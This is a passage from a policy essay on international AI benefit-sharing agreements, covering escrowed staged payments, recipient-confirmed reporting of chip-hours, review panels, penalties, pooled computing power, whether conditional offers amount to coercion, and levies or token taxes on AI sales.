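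### Who goes first

A country that complies first and waits for its reward takes all the risk. Article 12 of the Pandemic Agreement addresses this by requiring all parts of the pathogen system to start at the same time. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the parties to an AI deal take small, reversible steps, agree on penalties beforehand and put valuable resources in escrow, where a third party holds them until the terms are met.

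Suppose, as in the earlier example, that complying costs a country 10 and the promised payment is 20. If the country does everything first and the payment never comes, it loses 10. If the parties divide the deal into ten yearly steps, and each year the payer pays 2 before the country spends 1, the country never loses anything. The most the payer can lose in a year is 2.

Small steps would also let a country stop its inspections whenever a payment was late, and escrow reduces that danger. If contributors deposited two years of payments in advance, the trustee could keep paying during a dispute, and inspections would continue. At the levy rate above, the deposit would be about $2.2 billion. Finance ministries dislike leaving that much money idle, and the protection would last only two years.

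Some help has to come first to pay for inspectors and their training, and the initial duties should be light, such as reporting incidents.

*Sharing the AI Windfall* also raises a problem that none of these devices solves. Advanced AI could one day make the leading country so rich and secure that it would lose almost nothing by breaking its promises. A recipient government that takes this possibility seriously should prefer benefits it can keep, such as power lines, trained engineers and money already received, which are also among the safest to share.

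### Counting what arrives

Donors wrote the reports on climate technology and on Article 66.2, and they counted what they had sent. An AI commitment could instead count only what recipients confirm they have received. If a company promised Ghana 4 million hours of chip time, an office in Accra would report how many hours people had used, who had used them and what had kept others from using them.

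This rule would reverse the situation at the WTO, where the LDCs' silence helped donors claim that they had complied. But an overworked ministry may not fill in the form, and a recipient may misreport, either praising a donor to keep the aid coming or withholding confirmation to get more. Cloud companies already log every customer's use, so most of the form could be filled in automatically from those logs, and auditors could check a sample.

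Chip time, data and experts' work have no single agreed price. T20 South Africa's *Unlocking AI capacity in low and middle income countries* (2025), a paper for the G20, proposes common rules for valuing such contributions. Without them, a company could value its cloud credits at the full list price, although large customers pay much less. Reporting the hours provided as well as their dollar value would make inflated values easier to spot.

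### Who decides whether it is enough

The Paris Agreement's expert reviewers are not allowed to judge whether a country's support is adequate. In the pathogen talks, the Group for Equity, an alliance of 33 mostly developing countries, wants the system to have an advisory group and the WHO's director-general to act when someone breaches a standard contract. The EU has favoured oversight by the treaty's members and possible later reviews, according to the South Centre's summary of positions (2025).

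An AI agreement could have an independent panel estimate every three years what developing countries need to carry out their safety duties, as the ozone treaty's panel does, and rule every year on whether each contributor has delivered. The yearly ruling is much easier if a formula has already fixed the amounts, because the panel then has to compare what each contributor delivered with what it owed, not decide what a fair share would be.

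Governments can disable such a body without abolishing it. The WTO's appeal court has heard no cases since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges until too few remained. An AI panel could protect itself with a rule that members stay until they are replaced, but it still could not make a government accept its findings.

### What happens when someone doesn't deliver

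The contract should set the penalty from the start, so that nobody has to negotiate it during a dispute. If the company in the Ghanaian example delivered 3 million hours instead of 4 million, the missing hours would be worth $2.5 million at $2.50 an hour, and with a 25% surcharge the company would owe about $3.1 million. The trustee would pay Ghana from the company's deposit, which the company would then have to refill. During a chip shortage, a company might prefer to pay the penalty and sell the hours elsewhere, so the contract should value missing hours at the market price on the day.

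If a company refused to pay, Ghana or the fund could go to arbitration. A 1958 convention requires courts in more than 170 countries, including the United States and China, to enforce most foreign arbitration awards. Collecting from a government is much harder, because states have broad immunity in one another's courts. This is a strong reason to have companies, rather than governments, owe the money.

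The realistic penalties for governments that fail to pay are smaller. They could lose their votes on the fund's board, and their companies could lose the right to bid for its contracts. Recipients could also be allowed to delay some of their own duties until the money came, but inspections and incident reports should not be delayed. These penalties would not have kept the United States in the Green Climate Fund, since it gave up its board seat voluntarily.

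### Sharing computing power

Most recent proposals would pool computing power. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) draws on three models: the National AI Research Resource in the United States, the EU's joint supercomputing programme and a Japanese public facility for AI. It recommends that similar facilities have an explicit mandate to serve developing countries, with development banks and donors sharing the cost. Public-interest projects would get priority, and independent reviewers would check who qualified. The paper also recommends that users be able to move workloads from one provider to another.

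India could host such a pool. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) proposes that India use its public supercomputers to offer computing credits to partner countries, host models in many languages and train officials. The paper comes from a workshop of experts from rich and poor countries, who also suggested coalitions built around shared needs, such as cloud access or technical training, instead of the usual division into North and South.

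Others look to the G20. T20 Brasil, a network of think tanks, called in 2024 for a G20 agreement on computing power that would make decisions about AI less unilateral. Oxford researchers published *Equitable Compute Cooperation and the Role of the G20* in September 2026, a few months before Britain took over the G20 presidency. The G20 is a sensible place to start because its members control most of the world's advanced chips and several of them are developing countries. But it has no permanent staff and its declarations aren't binding. It could announce a pool of computing time, but another body would have to run it.

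The owner of the machines would also have influence over their users. Duke Deep Tech, a programme at Duke University, argues that shared computing power can protect countries' freedom of action only if its governance is transparent and legitimate. To meet that standard, a pool would need at least published rules for allocating computing time and a way to appeal decisions.

Computing power does little for a country without affordable, reliable electricity and good internet connections. A cluster of 490 advanced chips draws roughly 0.7 megawatts, including cooling. At 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $900,000 a year, and every power cut interrupts the work. Users also need a good internet connection, and a speaker at the Internet Governance Forum's *Bridging the Compute Divide* (2025) described "compute deserts" that lack one. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*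 (2026) reports that weak infrastructure also makes it harder for researchers to collect local data, so AI systems represent local languages and cultures poorly.

Many of these countries should not begin by buying chips, which lose much of their value within a few years. A university in Accra can rent time on machines in another country, and for most research the distance hardly matters. But the internet connection, the engineers, the local data and someone to allocate the computing time have to be in Ghana. A commitment could therefore state each country's share in chip-hours but let the country exchange some of them for cables, scholarships or data collection. Chad might exchange nearly all of its share for the first few years. Ministers might choose things unrelated to AI, so the fund would need a list of permitted uses.

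### Is a conditional offer coercion?

Dennis and colleagues list coercion among the main dangers of benefit sharing, because a powerful state could use sharing to push a weaker one into policies against its own interests. Wiaterek and Snoeij compare benefit sharing to foreign aid, describe it as another tool in the rivalry between the United States and China, and warn that it may create dependency.

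In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a test for telling threats from offers. A proposal is a threat if refusing it leaves you worse off than you would have been in the normal and morally expected course of events. It is an offer if accepting it leaves you better off and refusing it leaves you no worse off. A fund that gives Kenya computing time in return for inspections is making an offer, because Kenya is no worse off if it refuses. A government that cuts Kenyan companies off from services they already buy, and restores access once Kenya signs, is making a threat.

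The difficulty is deciding what is "morally expected". If Gabriel and Kasirzadeh are right that everyone has a claim to benefit from advanced technology, then withholding a poor country's share until it signs is a threat, even if the country never had the share before. People who disagree with them will see an ordinary trade. Negotiators will not settle the question, but they can work around it by splitting the benefits in two. Every poor country would get an unconditional basic package that includes connectivity, warnings of disease outbreaks, and simple tools for clinics and farms. Only larger benefits, such as big allocations of chip time, would depend on safety duties.

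The agreement could also rule out conditions that do nothing for safety, such as a duty to use the donor's cloud service or vote with the donor at the UN. A board divided equally between rich and developing countries, like the ozone fund's, could decide disputed cases. This design weakens the incentive to sign, because the more a country gets unconditionally, the less it gains by signing. A very poor government may also accept almost any terms, even if developing countries hold half the board's seats.

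### Sudden cut-off

In *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026) ask the G7 for enforceable guarantees of safe and durable access to computing power, data, models and platforms. Such a guarantee could list the only grounds for ending a country's service and require a year's notice. A provider would still need to be able to block an account immediately if someone was using it for an attack, but Nigeria's hospitals should not lose their software because of one criminal in Lagos.

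The provider could also deposit the weights of an older model with a trustee, who would release them to the recipient country if the service stopped without a valid reason. Business software contracts often contain a similar arrangement for source code. Releasing the older model would have to add little danger, so it would be less capable than the model the country had lost.

No contract could have prevented the shutdown of June 2026, but a guarantee can provide compensation and a fallback in such a case.

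### If the United States refuses

Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can lead on AI guardrails through its G20 presidency but needs the United States and China on board. Their support is clearly needed for safety rules, but less clearly for raising money. The EU, Britain, India and Brazil could charge a levy on AI sales in their own markets without Washington's agreement. If half of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue came from customers outside the United States, and all those customers' countries took part, a 1 per cent levy would raise about $540 million a year.

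The American government would probably retaliate against a benefit-sharing levy. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on digital services, which fell largely on American companies, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. The American government could easily attack a levy that Canada imposed alone in the same way, but would find it harder to attack one that the EU and India imposed together. A benefit-sharing fund could start without American money, but it could not share much advanced computing power without American export licences.

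### Chinese offers that ask for less

Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes a split that makes a single bargain harder to reach. China asks for no inspections, so a stricter offer looks burdensome by comparison.

A country could sign the stricter safety regime, claim its chip time and still use Chinese models, as long as it met the same safety standards for every model it used. The regime's main attraction would then be its definite benefits, whereas a country that got less than it hoped for from the World AI Cooperation Organization would have no commitment to enforce.

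Developing countries could also press China for enforceable contracts on chips. China belongs to the Group for Equity, which has demanded such contracts from drug manufacturers, so governments that negotiated alongside China could reasonably ask it for the same. China might refuse, but it would have trouble explaining why its AI companies should be exempt from a requirement it supports for vaccine makers.

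### Moving to escape the levy

If only one country taxed its AI companies, they could move their profits or headquarters abroad. A levy on sales is much harder to avoid, because it applies where the customer is. A company that moved from San Francisco to Dubai would still owe a 1 per cent levy on its sales in Germany, just as foreign software sellers owe European value added tax.

*Position* (2026) argues for taxing AI use through token taxes. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and companies already bill many customers by the token. The paper points out that countries that host chips and AI companies can decide how to tax them, while countries that rent computing power from abroad will be left behind unless new usage taxes benefit both groups. Under a usage tax, Kenya could collect revenue from every AI service sold there.

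Tokens are awkward to tax, however. Models differ in price per token, and each developer divides text into tokens differently, so a tax on the price would be fairer than a tax on the count. But companies could hide the price by including AI in a subscription to office software. Open-weight models would escape the tax almost entirely, because nobody sends a bill when a company runs a downloaded model on its own machines. Officials could tax only the users of these models who rented chips, through the cloud company's bill. Avoiding the tax would give customers a small extra reason to choose open-weight models.
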